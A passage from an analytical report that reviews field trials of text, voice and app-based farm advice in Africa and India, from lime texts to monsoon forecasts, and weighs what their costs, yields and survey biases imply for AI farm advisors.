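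The lottery does not solve this problem. If farmers in both groups forget purchases at the same rate, the comparison is still roughly right. But only the farmers who received texts had spent a season reading that they should use lime, so only they knew which answer would please the interviewer. A funder who had only the survey from the agro-dealer program would have thought the program more than twice as effective as the coupons showed.

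Fertilizer did not show this pattern. The coupons missed most purchases. In the agro-dealer program, 16% of control farmers reported using the recommended fertilizer, and 2% bought it with a coupon. Yet the surveys did not show a larger effect of the texts than the coupon data did. Developers therefore can't correct farmers' reports by discounting them all by a fixed amount.

An AI advisor that asks its own users whether they followed its advice is in a worse position than these researchers, because it has no control group and the farmer is answering the service that advised her. A developer who chooses between two versions of an advisor by the share of users who answer yes could pick the one that repeats its recommendation more insistently, even if it doesn't lead farmers to spread any more lime.

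### Where the 46-to-1 estimate comes from

Fabregas and colleagues estimate that texts about lime and fertilizer can bring farmers $46 for every dollar spent on sending them. They did not measure harvests or profits, so they combined the extra purchases with yield gains from separate field trials, some of them run by One Acre Fund or by Kremer and other economists. On average, each farmer in the treatment groups bought 1.18 kg more lime and 0.43 kg more fertilizer. With maize worth $0.36 a kilogram after harvest and transport costs, the gain per farmer is

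Lime: 1.18 × (1.03 × 0.36 − 0.16) ≈ $0.25

Fertilizer: 0.43 × (2.48 × 0.36 − 0.74) ≈ $0.07

In each bracket, the first number is the extra maize from one kilogram of the input and the last is the cost of buying, carrying and spreading that kilogram. The total is $0.32 per farmer. Seven texts at the bulk price of $0.001 each cost $0.007, which gives a ratio of 46 to 1.

The ratio is high because texts sent in bulk cost almost nothing. At the roughly $0.01 per text that the programs paid, it falls below 5 to 1. The bulk estimate leaves out the cost of designing and testing the messages. When the researchers added about $1,500 for this and spread it over all the farmers who received texts, the ratio was between 4 to 1 and 14 to 1. It would be lower for a service with only a few thousand users, because each user's share of that cost would be larger.

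The benefits are less certain than the costs. The 95% range for extra lime runs from 0.10 kg to 2.27 kg, which alone moves the ratio from about 12 to about 78. The yield figure for lime is the median of four field trials, in which 10 kg of lime added between 2 kg and 18 kg of maize. At the low end, a farmer would spend $1.60 to grow maize worth $0.72. For fertilizer, a price rise of a little over 20% would turn the gain into a loss even at the average yield. World urea prices rose by much more than that in early 2026. Had shop prices followed, the same texts would have persuaded farmers to buy fertilizer at a loss, and would still have looked successful in the purchase records.

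Texts look cost-effective for anyone who already has farmers' phone numbers and sound advice to send. Getting one more farmer to try lime cost about $1.50 by text and $38 to $46 through field days. The closest alternative in cost was a One Acre Fund scheme that paid its field officers $0.50 for each farmer who bought lime. It raised purchases by 13 percentage points, far more than any of the texts did, at $1.88 per additional buyer. But a commission would presumably work just as well for a product farmers didn't need.

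### A voice service for cotton farmers in Gujarat

Avaaj Otalo, a phone line for cotton farmers in Gujarat, India, is the most like an AI advisor of these older services. Farmers could call for free, record a question in their own language and later hear an agronomist's recorded answer. They could also listen to answers given to other farmers. Every week the service called them with a recorded message about weather, pests and crops.

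In *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice* (2020), Cole and Fernando report a two-year trial with 1,200 households in 40 villages, starting in 2011. A third of the households got a phone advice service, a third got the service and one training session a year, and a third got neither. The training made little difference, so the researchers mostly combine the first two groups and compare them with the third.

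Nearly 90% of farmers called in to the service, 40% asked a question, and the average farmer spent almost seven hours on it over the two years, more than half of that listening to the weekly messages. The top tenth of users accounted for 70% of call-in time. Users rated their trust in farm information received by phone almost six points higher than the control group did, on a scale of 1 to 10.

The effect on farming was much smaller. Farmers' cotton practices moved about an eighth of a standard deviation toward the recommendations, mainly in their choice of seed. Cole and Fernando advise caution even about this result, because they tested many outcomes and some would look significant by chance. Spending on inputs rose by about 8%, or $30 a year, mostly for seed and irrigation.

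Cotton yields rose by 3 kg an acre, from a base of 695 kg, and profits rose by 1.4%, but neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers had calculated from their first survey that they could reliably detect a yield gain of 11.5% or more, or a profit gain of 17.5% or more. Their final estimates were more precise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly −3.5% to +4.4% for cotton yields and −4% to +6.5% for profits. A gain of a few percent is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

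Whether the Gujarat farmers came out ahead depends on a few percent of yield. Cole and Fernando cite a review of six trials of digital advice in India and Africa that found an average yield gain of about 4%, ranging from 0 to 8%. If the Gujarat farmers gained 4%, they came out about $77 a year ahead after paying for the extra inputs. If they gained less than about 1.1%, following the advice lost them money. The service would look successful in both cases if it were judged by calls, trust and adoption.

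At the end of the trial, farmers who had used the service offered an average of about 90 rupees for another nine months of it, compared with 72 rupees from those who had not used it. Providing the service for nine months had cost about $7 per farmer, or more than 400 rupees, though the cost per farmer falls steeply as the service expands.

Noisy harvest data can easily mislead. In a 2016 draft, Cole and Fernando reported that the service raised cumin yields by 28%, and cotton yields by 8.6% among farmers who got reminder calls. In the published version, cumin yields were lower among users after one year and higher after two, and the researchers no longer claim a systematic gain for any crop.

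### Sugarcane in Kenya and market prices in Maharashtra

Only one of the trials here found a clear gain in yields, and the gain did not hold up when the company involved repeated the trial. The Mumias Sugar Company in western Kenya texted farming advice to smallholders who grew cane for it. J-PAL's *Contract Farming, Technology Adoption and Agricultural Productivity* puts the project at about 2,000 farmers. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues, 2013), a draft marked preliminary, found that the texts raised yields by 11.5%. The gain was concentrated among farmers who had no training in agronomy and little contact with the company's staff, which makes sense if the texts replaced advice that other farmers were already getting.

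The company then sent advice by text in a second trial, but this time the advice had no significant effect on yields. Casaburi and Kremer (2017) wrote in *Management Information Systems and Firm Performance* that they were still investigating why.

The same project also tested a phone service that let farmers report late deliveries of inputs to the company. According to Casaburi and colleagues, the service cut the share of late fertilizer deliveries by 21.6%, and some neighbors who had not complained got their fertilizer too. For a farmer whose fertilizer has not arrived, this service is probably more useful than a text about when to apply it.

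In the Indian state of Maharashtra, the news company Thomson Reuters sold farmers a text service with crop prices, weather and growing advice for about $1.50 a month. Fafchamps and Minten (2012), in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, tested it in 100 villages. J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers* puts the sample at 933 farmers. Farmers who received the texts said the service had influenced a number of their decisions, and there were small signs that they changed where they sold and how they graded their crops. But on average they got no better price than the control group, and Cole and Fernando note that the trial also found no effect on how they farmed. As with lime, farmers credited the advice with more influence than the outcomes suggest.

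### Different effects or small trials

The six East African experiments suggest that the results of phone advice, often described as mixed, vary because some trials were small, not because the advice works only in some places. Four of the six found a significant effect on lime purchases, and the two that didn't were the smallest. KALRO's trial, taken alone, looks like a failure, with an odds ratio of 0.87. But with 773 farmers, its confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.42, which includes the combined estimate of 1.19. Fabregas and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all six programs had the same effect on the odds.

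Small trials also overestimate the effects they do find. If phone advice raises yields by 4%, a trial that can reliably detect only gains of 11.5% or more will usually find no significant effect. To be significant, its estimate has to reach about 8%, twice the true effect. The 11.5% estimate from the first sugarcane trial may be an example. If so, the weaker result in the second trial is unsurprising.

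Six experiments are too few to show that the effect is the same everywhere, and these six were similar. All of them promoted lime, a cheap input, to maize farmers, and half worked with One Acre Fund clients who could order it on credit. The Maharashtra texts gave farmers different information for a different purpose, so we can learn little about lime from their failure to raise prices. The researchers are also not fully independent. Kremer is on the board of Precision Development, which helped fund the East African research, and Cole co-founded it. However, they used purchase records when surveys would have made the programs look better, and they published a voice trial that found no gain in profit.

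Simple phone advice probably has a small effect on what farmers buy and do, and its average effect on yields, if any, is probably a few percent at most. An AI advisor could do better because it can answer a farmer's own questions, but Avaaj Otalo did this with human agronomists and did not measurably raise farmers' profits.

### From purchases to welfare

The East African records show that a farmer bought lime, but not whether she spread it, whether her field needed it, or what she went without to pay for it.

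A farmer advised to apply lime may not have needed it, because the advice was based on soil tests from the area, not from her plot. Where the programs recommended lime, 68% of soil tests were below a pH of 5.5 and 90% were below 6.0. The researchers limited the risk by suggesting that farmers start with small trials, and the average farmer in the treatment groups spent less than a dollar extra on lime. With a more expensive input, the same error rate would cost farmers more.

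It is harder to tell what a farmer gave up to buy the recommended inputs. Across the programs, the texts did not reduce purchases of inputs they didn't mention. But in the agro-dealer program, farmers who received texts used less of the other inputs the researchers asked about, hybrid seed and pesticides. If a family pays for lime by planting cheaper seed, the coupon records an adoption even though the harvest may be no better.

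Good advice can also lead farmers to buy less. In the same program, farmers in areas where lime was not recommended bought about 1.6 kg less of it if they received texts, though the earlier program had no such effect. This saved them money they would otherwise have wasted. A seller who pays for an advisor, or a developer who grades one by how many inputs its users buy, would count this as a loss.

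## Randomized trials of personalized advice

Adding details about local soil did not make the texts that Fabregas and colleagues studied more effective, but AI advisors could tailor advice much more closely. A farmer can send a photo of her crop or describe her field, and the answer should suit her soil, budget and season. Several research teams have tested whether such advice works better, using agronomists or simpler software instead of a language model. In the largest trial, personalizing the advice had almost no benefit, while in two smaller trials in Nigeria, yields and incomes were higher with personalized advice.

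### Crop photos and agronomists in India and Kenya

*Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) reports a trial that ran for three seasons in 2022 and 2023, in 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned whole villages, so that neighbors would not share messages or envy each other's. In half of the villages, agronomists looked at smartphone photos of each farmer's crop and wrote advice for that farmer. In the other half, farmers got standard messages. The researchers planned to send every farmer one message every 14 days, so that the two groups would differ in the kind of advice but not the amount.

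Indian farmers took the photos themselves with an app. In Kenya, a trained "champion farmer" in each village took them for the neighbors and passed on the replies, which farmers also got by text. The agronomists considered the photos, the weather, and problems on nearby farms. If they had no photo from a farmer, they used photos of neighboring fields.

The standard messages followed a crop calendar that started from each farmer's reported sowing date, so a farmer read about irrigation when her own crop was due for it. The trial therefore measures what photos and an expert's judgment add to advice that already matches the crop and the date. Because every village was offered messages of some kind, the trial can't show whether the messages were better than none.

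At the end of the trial, 44% of farmers in the comparison group said the advice was tailored to their crop's needs. The share was 0.3 percentage points higher in the personalized group (95% interval about −3 to +4). The two groups did equally well on a test of the messages' content and used about the same number of recommended technologies. Yields were 2.3% lower with personalized advice (interval −6.5% to +1.8%), so a gain of more than 2% across the whole sample is unlikely. Kenyan farmers with personalized advice were 10 percentage points less likely to say the advice had lowered their costs.

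One of the few differences was in labor. Farmers with personalized advice hired men for about three fewer hours over the season, from a base of 19, and women in the family did about an hour and a half more unpaid work. Ceballos and colleagues suggest that families did small jobs while in the field taking photos. But the change was largest in Kenya, where the champion farmer took the photos. The trial had about 30 outcomes, so the change could also be partly due to chance.

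### Why farmers saw no difference

Most of the Indian farmers in the personalized group got little personal advice. The agronomists sent them roughly 22,000 messages, of which 46% contained no advice, only a note such as "your crop is doing well." Another 52% gave general advice on prevention, much like the standard messages. Fewer than 2% dealt with a problem the agronomist had seen in that farmer's field, compared with 61% in Kenya.

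The Indian results are therefore weak evidence about personalized advice. They show what can happen when a service promises such advice and the crops mostly look healthy. The Kenyan half is a better test, but farmers there did not notice much difference either. In the comparison group, 27% called the advice tailored, and the share in the personalized group was only about 3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The Kenyan yield estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from a 19% loss to a 12% gain.

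Low enrollment also diluted the effect. Only about 10% of invited Indian farmers joined in the first season, and 27% had by the last. In Kenya, where farmers only had to let the champion sign them up, roughly three quarters enrolled for maize. However, the results were similar among farmers who had received at least one message.

Many farmers also couldn't use the messages they received. Only around 60% of those who remembered getting messages said they had understood them, and in Kenya the main reason for not understanding was poor literacy. Replacing the agronomists who looked at these farmers' photos with an AI image classifier would make the service cheaper, but it would not solve this problem.

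### Matching engaged farmers with similar ones

Ceballos and colleagues then asked whether farmers who read the messages did better. They counted a farmer as engaged if she said she had received messages and read at least a quarter of them. They estimated each farmer's chance of being engaged from traits such as age, education and landholding, and matched every engaged farmer with three unengaged farmers who had a similar chance, grew the same crop and got the same type of advice. This method is called *propensity score matching*.

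Engaged farmers thought more highly of the advice and used more of the recommended technologies. Those who received standard messages used 0.17 more technologies than the farmers they were matched with, and those who received personalized messages used 0.13 more, from a base of about 1.7. The difference between the two types of advice could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that developers should work on getting farmers to engage with advice, not just on personalizing it.

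That conclusion is less well supported than the finding that personalizing made little difference, because matching balances only the traits the survey recorded, while the lottery also balanced unmeasured traits on average. A farmer keen to improve her farm will probably read more messages, but she will also talk to more neighbors and try more new methods, so she might have done just as well without the service. Cause can also run the other way, since a farmer who finds the first messages useful keeps reading.

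The trial's own data show that such comparisons can mislead. In India, farmers who received more messages reported more crop damage, even when the messages were standard. The messages almost certainly did not cause the damage. Perhaps farmers who were having trouble had more reason to stay enrolled.

In a second matching analysis, farmers who felt the advice was tailored knew more and adopted more than similar farmers who did not feel this way. But a farmer may call advice tailored because it worked for her, so this comparison can't show that feeling that advice is tailored leads farmers to act.

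### RiceAdvice in Nigeria

*One Size Fits All?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer benefit from an app that works out fertilizer plans for rice. According to *RiceAdvice*, a policy brief from AfricaRice, the research center that developed the app, the farmer answers about 20 questions, including which variety she grows, what her water supply and usual yield are, which fertilizers she can buy and what they cost. She and an extension agent choose a target yield she can afford to aim for, typically about a ton per hectare above her usual one. The app then recommends which fertilizers to use, how much and when.

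The trial covered 700 households in 35 villages in the state of Kano in 2016 and 2017. In 17 villages, agents gave farmers the government's standard recommendation. In 13, they gave farmers the app's plan. In the remaining five, farmers got the app's plan plus all the recommended fertilizer for free. Agents visited every farm two to four times a season, so extra attention can't explain the results.

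The plan alone raised yields by 7%, or about 250 kg per hectare, and profits by 10%, or about $120 per hectare. The 95% range for the yield gain is wide, from just above zero to about 13%. A 7% gain is within the range for the Kenyan farmers in the photo trial, so the two results are consistent.

On average, farmers with the app used about as much fertilizer as those without it. Some used more than before and others used less. They also changed the balance between urea and compound fertilizer and applied the compound fertilizer earlier. This kind of advice is unusually easy to follow because a farmer can do better without spending more.

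The farmers who got free fertilizer harvested 20% more than the comparison group and earned 23% more, even after the researchers deducted the fertilizer's value. On average they used no more fertilizer than the comparison group, so they probably did better because they had the right products at the right time. But with only five villages, good irrigation or a capable agent in one or two of them could explain part of the difference.

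AfricaRice estimates that universal use of the app would bring Kano's 124,000 rice farmers a net gain of $59 million. The trial supports a gain of only about $13 million a season from advice alone, at $120 per hectare and an average of 0.87 hectares of rice per farmer. Three of the trial's four authors worked at AfricaRice, which is another reason to repeat the trial independently.

### Maize advice that included price risk

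Fertilizer advice rarely covers how much crop prices may vary. Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021), in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, tested whether maize farmers act differently when they know this risk. Their trial covered 792 households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria, randomly divided into three equal groups.

The first group got the official recommendation for the whole region. The second got a plan for one maize plot from Nutrient Expert, a program that agents run on a tablet or phone, along with advice on how to apply the fertilizer and an estimate of what it would earn at the current maize price. Farmers in the third group also learned how much that price could vary. For 2017, agents showed them three prices for a 100 kg bag, based on nine years of sales after harvest: 6,625, 8,086 and 10,569 naira. Prices had been below the lowest figure a quarter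 of the time and above the highest just as often.

The highest of these prices is 60% above the lowest. In the earlier fertilizer example, a 60% higher maize price would raise the best nitrogen dose from 57 kg to 73 kg, so a farmer who knows only one price can easily choose a poor dose.

Both kinds of plan changed how farmers applied fertilizer. For example, the share who put it next to each plant instead of scattering it rose by 15 to 23 percentage points. But only farmers who had seen the range of prices clearly used more fertilizer, and across that whole group the increase was clear only in the second year. VoxDev reports effects after two years of 25% more fertilizer, 19% higher yields and 14% higher net revenue. These figures presumably describe that third group, the only one whose fertilizer use and net revenue clearly rose.

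Even so, farmers stayed far below the recommended dose. Before the trial, they applied an average of about 93 kg of nutrients per hectare, while the program recommended about 242 kg. Among farmers who had been using less than recommended, those who saw the range of prices added 26 kg, about a sixth of the gap. Staying below the recommended dose may have been the right choice for farmers who couldn't afford to lose the cost of a full one.

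Surprisingly, information about risk led farmers to invest more. The researchers suggest that it made the advice more credible. But the third group also got a better forecast. Its prices came from the months after harvest, when farmers sell, while the second group had only the price before planting. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the range from that of the better forecast. It also left out drought risk, because the program could not use local rainfall records.

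### Soil tests and vouchers in Malawi

In Malawi, the government sells many farmers a subsidized package of one bag of urea and one bag of compound fertilizer, whatever their soil needs. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to improve on this with 2,034 households in 113 villages. One group got a soil test on a plot they chose and a recommendation based on the results. Another got the same plus a voucher worth about $100 for any fertilizer at a nearby shop. A third got none of these.

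The recommendation alone had no detectable effect. With the voucher, farmers used about 30 kg more fertilizer on the tested plot and harvested about 19% more maize from it. These gains don't show that the advice worked once farmers could pay for it, because the extra fertilizer was half urea and half compound, like the government's package, and almost nobody bought the potassium or lime that many of the soil tests showed was needed. The voucher group followed their recommendations less closely than farmers who got only the test, because they had more money to spend on the usual products.

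At local farm prices, the extra maize was worth less than the voucher. Farmers were still better off, mainly because the voucher paid for fertilizer they would have bought anyway.

| Service | How farmers got the advice | Comparison group | Change in yield | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from photos, India and Kenya | App, text or champion farmer | Messages timed to the sowing date | −2% (could be chance) | None detected |
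| RiceAdvice, Nigeria | Visits from an agent | Official recommendation, with visits | +7% | +10% |
| RiceAdvice with free fertilizer | Visits from an agent | Official recommendation, with visits | +20% | +23% |
| Nutrient Expert with a range of prices, Nigeria | Agent with a tablet or phone | Official recommendation | +19% | +14% (net revenue) |
| Soil test, Malawi | Private extension agent | No test or voucher | None detected | None detected |
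| Soil test with voucher, Malawi | Private extension agent | No test or voucher | +19% (total harvest from the plot) | Higher, mainly from lower spending |

### When personalized advice pays off

These trials differ in crop, country, delivery and comparison group, so they can't show which of these explains the different results. Agents explained the advice in person in both Nigerian trials, which probably helped farmers who could not have read a text. But delivery by agents isn't enough on its own, since agents also delivered the soil tests in Malawi and farmers ignored the results.

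What farmers had to do to follow the advice seems to matter more. RiceAdvice mostly changed how farmers used fertilizer they were already buying. In a Bangladeshi trial that Assefa and colleagues review, farmers compared rice leaves with a color chart to judge whether the crop needed urea, and they cut their urea use by 8% without losing yield. The Malawian farmers, by contrast, had to buy unfamiliar products that local shops may not have stocked. One exception is Ethiopia, where soil-test recommendations raised fertilizer use and yields without any subsidy.

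A Tanzanian trial in the same review shows that farmers will sometimes buy an unfamiliar product. Of the farmers who got only a voucher, 4% used ammonium sulfate, compared with 50% of those who also got a recommendation. But 92% of the plots lacked sulfur, so nearly every farmer needed the same product. One message to the whole district might have worked almost as well as testing each plot.

The same doubt applies to the Nigerian maize trial. The program calculated a separate dose for each plot, but its advice on when and where to apply fertilizer was the same for everyone. Farmers who got a plan without the range of prices improved their timing and placement but did not clearly change the dose. The comparison group got no advice on timing or placement, so at least part of the benefit came from general advice, which a ministry could broadcast by radio. To measure what personalizing adds,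 researchers would have to compare personalized advice with the best single recommendation for the district. The photo trial, which came closest to this comparison, found the smallest effect.

Good personalized advice also needs local data. Before the Nigerian maize trial, agronomists ran field trials in the area for two seasons to measure how maize responded to each nutrient. Without such data, an AI advisor that knows a farmer's name, village and crop can still recommend a fertilizer dose calculated for someone else's soil. Even a test of her own soil may not be enough. Critics cited by Assefa and colleagues argue that soil varies too much within a single field, and tests contain too much error, for a test to support a recommendation for that field. AfricaRice limits its app to irrigated or well-watered rice, because elsewhere the response to nitrogen depends heavily on soil moisture. To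 cover drought-prone farms, the app would need soil information and either rainfall data or forecasts.

Asking a farmer more questions can replace some of this data, but it takes time. An agent using RiceAdvice asks about 20 questions, while FarmerChat asks one or two. One or two may be enough to identify a pest, but probably not to choose a dose.

### What Nigerian farmers would pay

*Try Before You Buy* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and Maertens, 2026), a later study by three of the researchers from the Nigerian maize trial, examined what farmers would pay for such advice. It used a choice experiment, in which people choose between versions of a service with different features and fees. Farmers who had not received the tailored advice were willing to pay around $1 to $2 a year, depending on the type of advice. Those who had received it free for two years were willing to pay 19% to 85% more, with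 the clearest increases for advice on soil fertility and markets. Even these farmers were willing to pay less than $4 a year, which did not cover the cost of providing the advice.

These amounts are much smaller than the $120 per hectare that rice farmers gained in Kano. But a farmer can't know in advance whether a plan will work, and she may not notice a 7% gain afterwards. She can also learn a good dose from a neighbor who paid for the advice. The small amounts therefore don't prove that the advice is worth little. The increase after two free years doesn't prove that the advice helped, either, because users of the Gujarat phone service also offered more for it than non-users did, without a measurable gain in profit.

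Oyinbo and colleagues argue for continued public funding of personalized advice, as with traditional extension. Farmers might be able to fund a chatbot themselves, because FarmerChat's stated cost of less than 50 cents per farmer a year is below what the Nigerian farmers would pay. But that cost doesn't include an agent who visits the farm, and both of the Nigerian services that raised yields relied on agents. If neither farmers nor governments pay for that help, sellers of farm inputs have a reason to. In the fertilizer example, biased advice earned the seller an extra $3.30 per hectare in one season, more than a farmer new to the service would pay for a year of unbiased advice.

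## Field evidence on advice in abnormal seasons

The maize plans tested in Nigeria relied on two seasons of field trials in the same area. Such measurements are a worse guide when the rains come late or a storm submerges the fields. But a farmer whose crop is in trouble may have more to gain from good advice, so phone advice could help more or less in a bad season. The most detailed evidence comes from a voice service in the Indian state of Odisha, where agronomists changed the advice with the weather and researchers followed farmers through two seasons with very different problems.

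### How Ama Krushi updated its advice

The Odisha government launched Ama Krushi, a free phone service, in 2018 with Precision Development, the nonprofit that also worked on the lime texts in Kenya. Ama Krushi builds on Avaaj Otalo, the Gujarat phone line, and like it combines weekly recorded messages with a hotline staffed by agronomists. When the government took it over in 2022, the service had 2.7 million users and cost $0.37 per farmer a year.

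*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agronomists kept the advice current. They sent sowing advice only after enough rain had fallen in an area, and told farmers to wait if the monsoon was late. When the India Meteorological Department warned of a cyclone, farmers in its path got an alert with advice on protecting their crops. The agronomists also matched advice to each farmer's land, so they did not recommend flood-tolerant seed on high ground or drought-tolerant seed on low ground.

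If many hotline callers in one area asked about the same pest or a lack of rain within a short time, the agronomists sent advice about it to every registered farmer there. Only 4% of farmers with the service submitted a question in the first season of the trial, but the other 96% could benefit from what those callers reported. An AI advisor that replies only to the farmer who asked does not use her question to help other farmers nearby.

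### Average gains over two seasons

The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers in five districts and offered the service to a random half of them. They surveyed only the 5,204 farmers recruited before the 2021 season, asking about their harvests in 2021 and 2022, and relied on satellite images for the rest.

Over the two seasons, farmers offered the service reported yields 1.7% higher and harvests 4.1% (about 100 kg of rice) higher than the control group's. They also planted slightly more land, though that difference could be due to chance. In the first season, the extra harvest came from farmers whose earlier yields had been below the local median. They harvested 7% more, and their larger planted area could explain about 60% of that gain.

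The researchers measured profits only in 2021 and only for about half of the surveyed farmers. Profits were 4% higher with the service, but the 95% range runs from a 19% fall to a 28% rise.

The service had a clearer effect on crop losses, which the researchers asked about in 2022. In the control group, 61% of farmers lost some of their rice and 21% lost more than half. The service reduced the share with such severe losses by 2 percentage points, or about a tenth. Severe losses from pests and disease fell by 26%, and those from weather other than floods fell by 24%.

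Farmers who had received about 50 calls a season did not report fewer severe losses to floods. If they had been trying to please the interviewer, as some farmers did in the lime trials, they probably would have reported fewer of these losses too.

### Heavy rain, drought and a river flood

In September 2021, two days of very heavy rain submerged many rice fields in areas where 30% of the farmers lived. A cyclone reached 46% of them that December, at harvest time. In August 2022, the Mahanadi river flooded areas where 17% of the farmers lived. Another 33% lived in areas that got too little rain during that year's growing season. Cole and colleagues identified these areas afterwards from rainfall records and government damage reports, and compared farmers with and without the service in each.

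| Farmers | Outcome | Change with the service | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, both seasons | Yield | +1.7% | 0.18 |
| All, both seasons | Harvest | +4.1% | 0.01 |
| All, 2022 | Severe crop loss | −10% | 0.05 |
| Heavy rain, 2021 | Yield | +6.8% | 0.23 |
| Heavy rain, 2021 | Harvest | +9.4% | 0.07 |
| Cyclone, 2021 | Harvest | +4.6% | 0.20 |
| Poor rain, 2022 | Severe crop loss | −21% | 0.07 |
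| River flooding, 2022 | Severe crop loss | +1% | 1.00 |

A corrected p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a result this strong anywhere in a group of tests if the service had no effect. The correction matters because the researchers ran 36 tests on the weather events alone. If the service had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold.

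After correction, the average gain in harvest and the average fall in severe losses are significant at the 5% level, the latter narrowly, but the average gain in yield is not. The 9.4% gain in harvest under heavy rain and the 21% fall in severe losses under poor rain are significant only at the 10% level. Cole and colleagues write in their introduction that the 21% fall is significant at the 1% level after correction, but the corrected p-value in their table is 0.074. They reported the same headline figures in a May 2025 revision.

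These results suggest that the service helped farmers in bad weather, but they are weaker evidence that it helped them more than it helped farmers elsewhere. In 2021, farmers offered the service harvested about 199 kg more than the control group in areas with heavy rain, and 28 kg more in other areas. The difference between those two gains has a corrected p-value of 0.20, as does the difference in the service's effect on severe losses between areas with poor rain and the rest. The lottery decided who got the service but not where the rain fell, so the areas with heavy rain may have differed in other ways that made advice more useful there.

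River flooding is the only event for which the researchers can rule out a large benefit from the service. In the flooded areas, 45% of control farmers lost more than half of their rice. The 95% range for the service's effect on that share runs from a decrease of about 4 percentage points to an increase of 5. This excludes a reduction as large as the one under poor rain, which would have been more than 9 points. The agronomists did not know in advance that the river would overflow, and Cole and colleagues doubt that a few days' notice would have helped much.

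### What the satellite yields add

To check the survey answers, the researchers mapped each farmer's main rice plot with GPS and used a model to estimate its yield from satellite images. They trained the model on 1,247 crop cuts, in which field staff harvest and weigh a sample of the crop. The model's typical error was 1,194 kg per hectare, more than a third of the average yield. Much of this error cancels out over thousands of plots, but the model also underestimates high yields and overestimates low ones, which makes any effect of the service look smaller.

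Satellite images showed a yield gain of about 0.5% from the service in 2021, which could be due to chance, and no detectable effect in 2022, even with all 13,675 farmers included. The images therefore weakly support the gain farmers reported for 2021 but not the one they reported for 2022.

Cole and colleagues suspect that the 2022 estimate failed because farmers plant different parts of a plot from year to year, so the boundaries mapped in 2021 no longer fitted. Their data support this, since the reported gain also disappeared when they recalculated farmers' own 2022 yields using the old boundaries. The satellite data were more useful for checking the effect of missed surveys. About a fifth of the farmers missed each survey, but their satellite yields were similar to those of the farmers who answered, so the missing answers probably don't explain the results.

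The researchers were not independent of the service. Two of the four worked for Precision Development, and Cole is on its board.

### Good and bad news about the monsoon

Ama Krushi's agronomists reacted mostly to rain that had already fallen or failed to fall, but a forecast can reach a farmer before she has bought seed or prepared her land. In India, the most useful date to forecast is the start of the local monsoon. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) estimate from past harvests that a monsoon three weeks late lowers rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%, even if the season's total rainfall is the same.

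Burlig and colleagues tested a monsoon forecast in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. They offered the forecast to farmers in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in 50, and neither to farmers in the other 100. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days ahead. It correctly predicted that the rains would start between June 11 and 19, followed by a dry spell and then steady rain from the end of June.

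Before anyone heard the forecast, interviewers asked each farmer when she expected the monsoon. Some expected it four weeks earlier than others. Because the predicted date was about average, it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rains and good news for those who had expected late ones.

According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who got bad news from the forecast planted 22% less land than similar farmers without it and were 31% less likely to add a new crop. Those who got good news planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers who had already expected an average date changed little. A researcher who looked only at the average area planted could have concluded that the forecast had no effect.

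Across all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%. A broader welfare index, which also included savings and assets, rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are narrowly significant at the 5% level.

The effect on profits is less clear, because floods in July damaged crops in many villages. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who got good news earned about $493 more from farming and those who got bad news earned $341 less, though both figures are imprecise. Burlig and colleagues argue that farmers who got bad news could still have gained by moving money and work off the farm. But these farmers' profits from other businesses rose by only about $80, which could be due to chance, and only 14% of the farmers in the trial owned such a business. The monsoon was average, so farmers who had expected early rains and planted more anyway may have done better.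 The forecast could still have reduced their risk, but the researchers report the welfare gain only for all farmers together, so it is unclear whether the bad-news group was better off.

Even among farmers who got good news, the October 2025 paper found no increase in farm profits unless the researchers left out those hit by the floods. The paper does not show that early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, a claim publicized by the University of Chicago, where most of the researchers work.

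Results from other forecast trials are less clear. In a review, the Innovation Commission (2025) reports that farmers in Colombia who got weather forecasts and prices by text spent $103 less on labor, but the estimate is imprecise.

The Telangana trial also measured the value of a forecast only in a year when it was right. The interviewers told farmers that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years. If a correct forecast gains a farmer G and a wrong one costs her L, its average value over many years is

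V = 0.74G − 0.26L

This is positive as long as the loss from a wrong forecast is less than about 2.8 times the gain from a correct one. That seems likely, but the trial can't confirm it because no farmer in it acted on a wrong date.

### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

India's agriculture ministry began sending such forecasts on a large scale before it used AI to make them. In 2024, it texted forecasts to 9.45 million farmers, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. About 850,000 of those farmers, in Telangana, got the Potsdam forecast.

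In 2025, the ministry switched to AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of relying only on the equations of physics. Most public forecasts had covered only when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at India's southern tip, and that date has almost no relation to when the rains reach farms elsewhere. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers compared six AI models on how well they predicted the local start of the rains, which farmers need to know to plan their planting. They chose two, Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and combined them with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. The resulting forecasts gave probabilities for when the rains would start instead of a single date.

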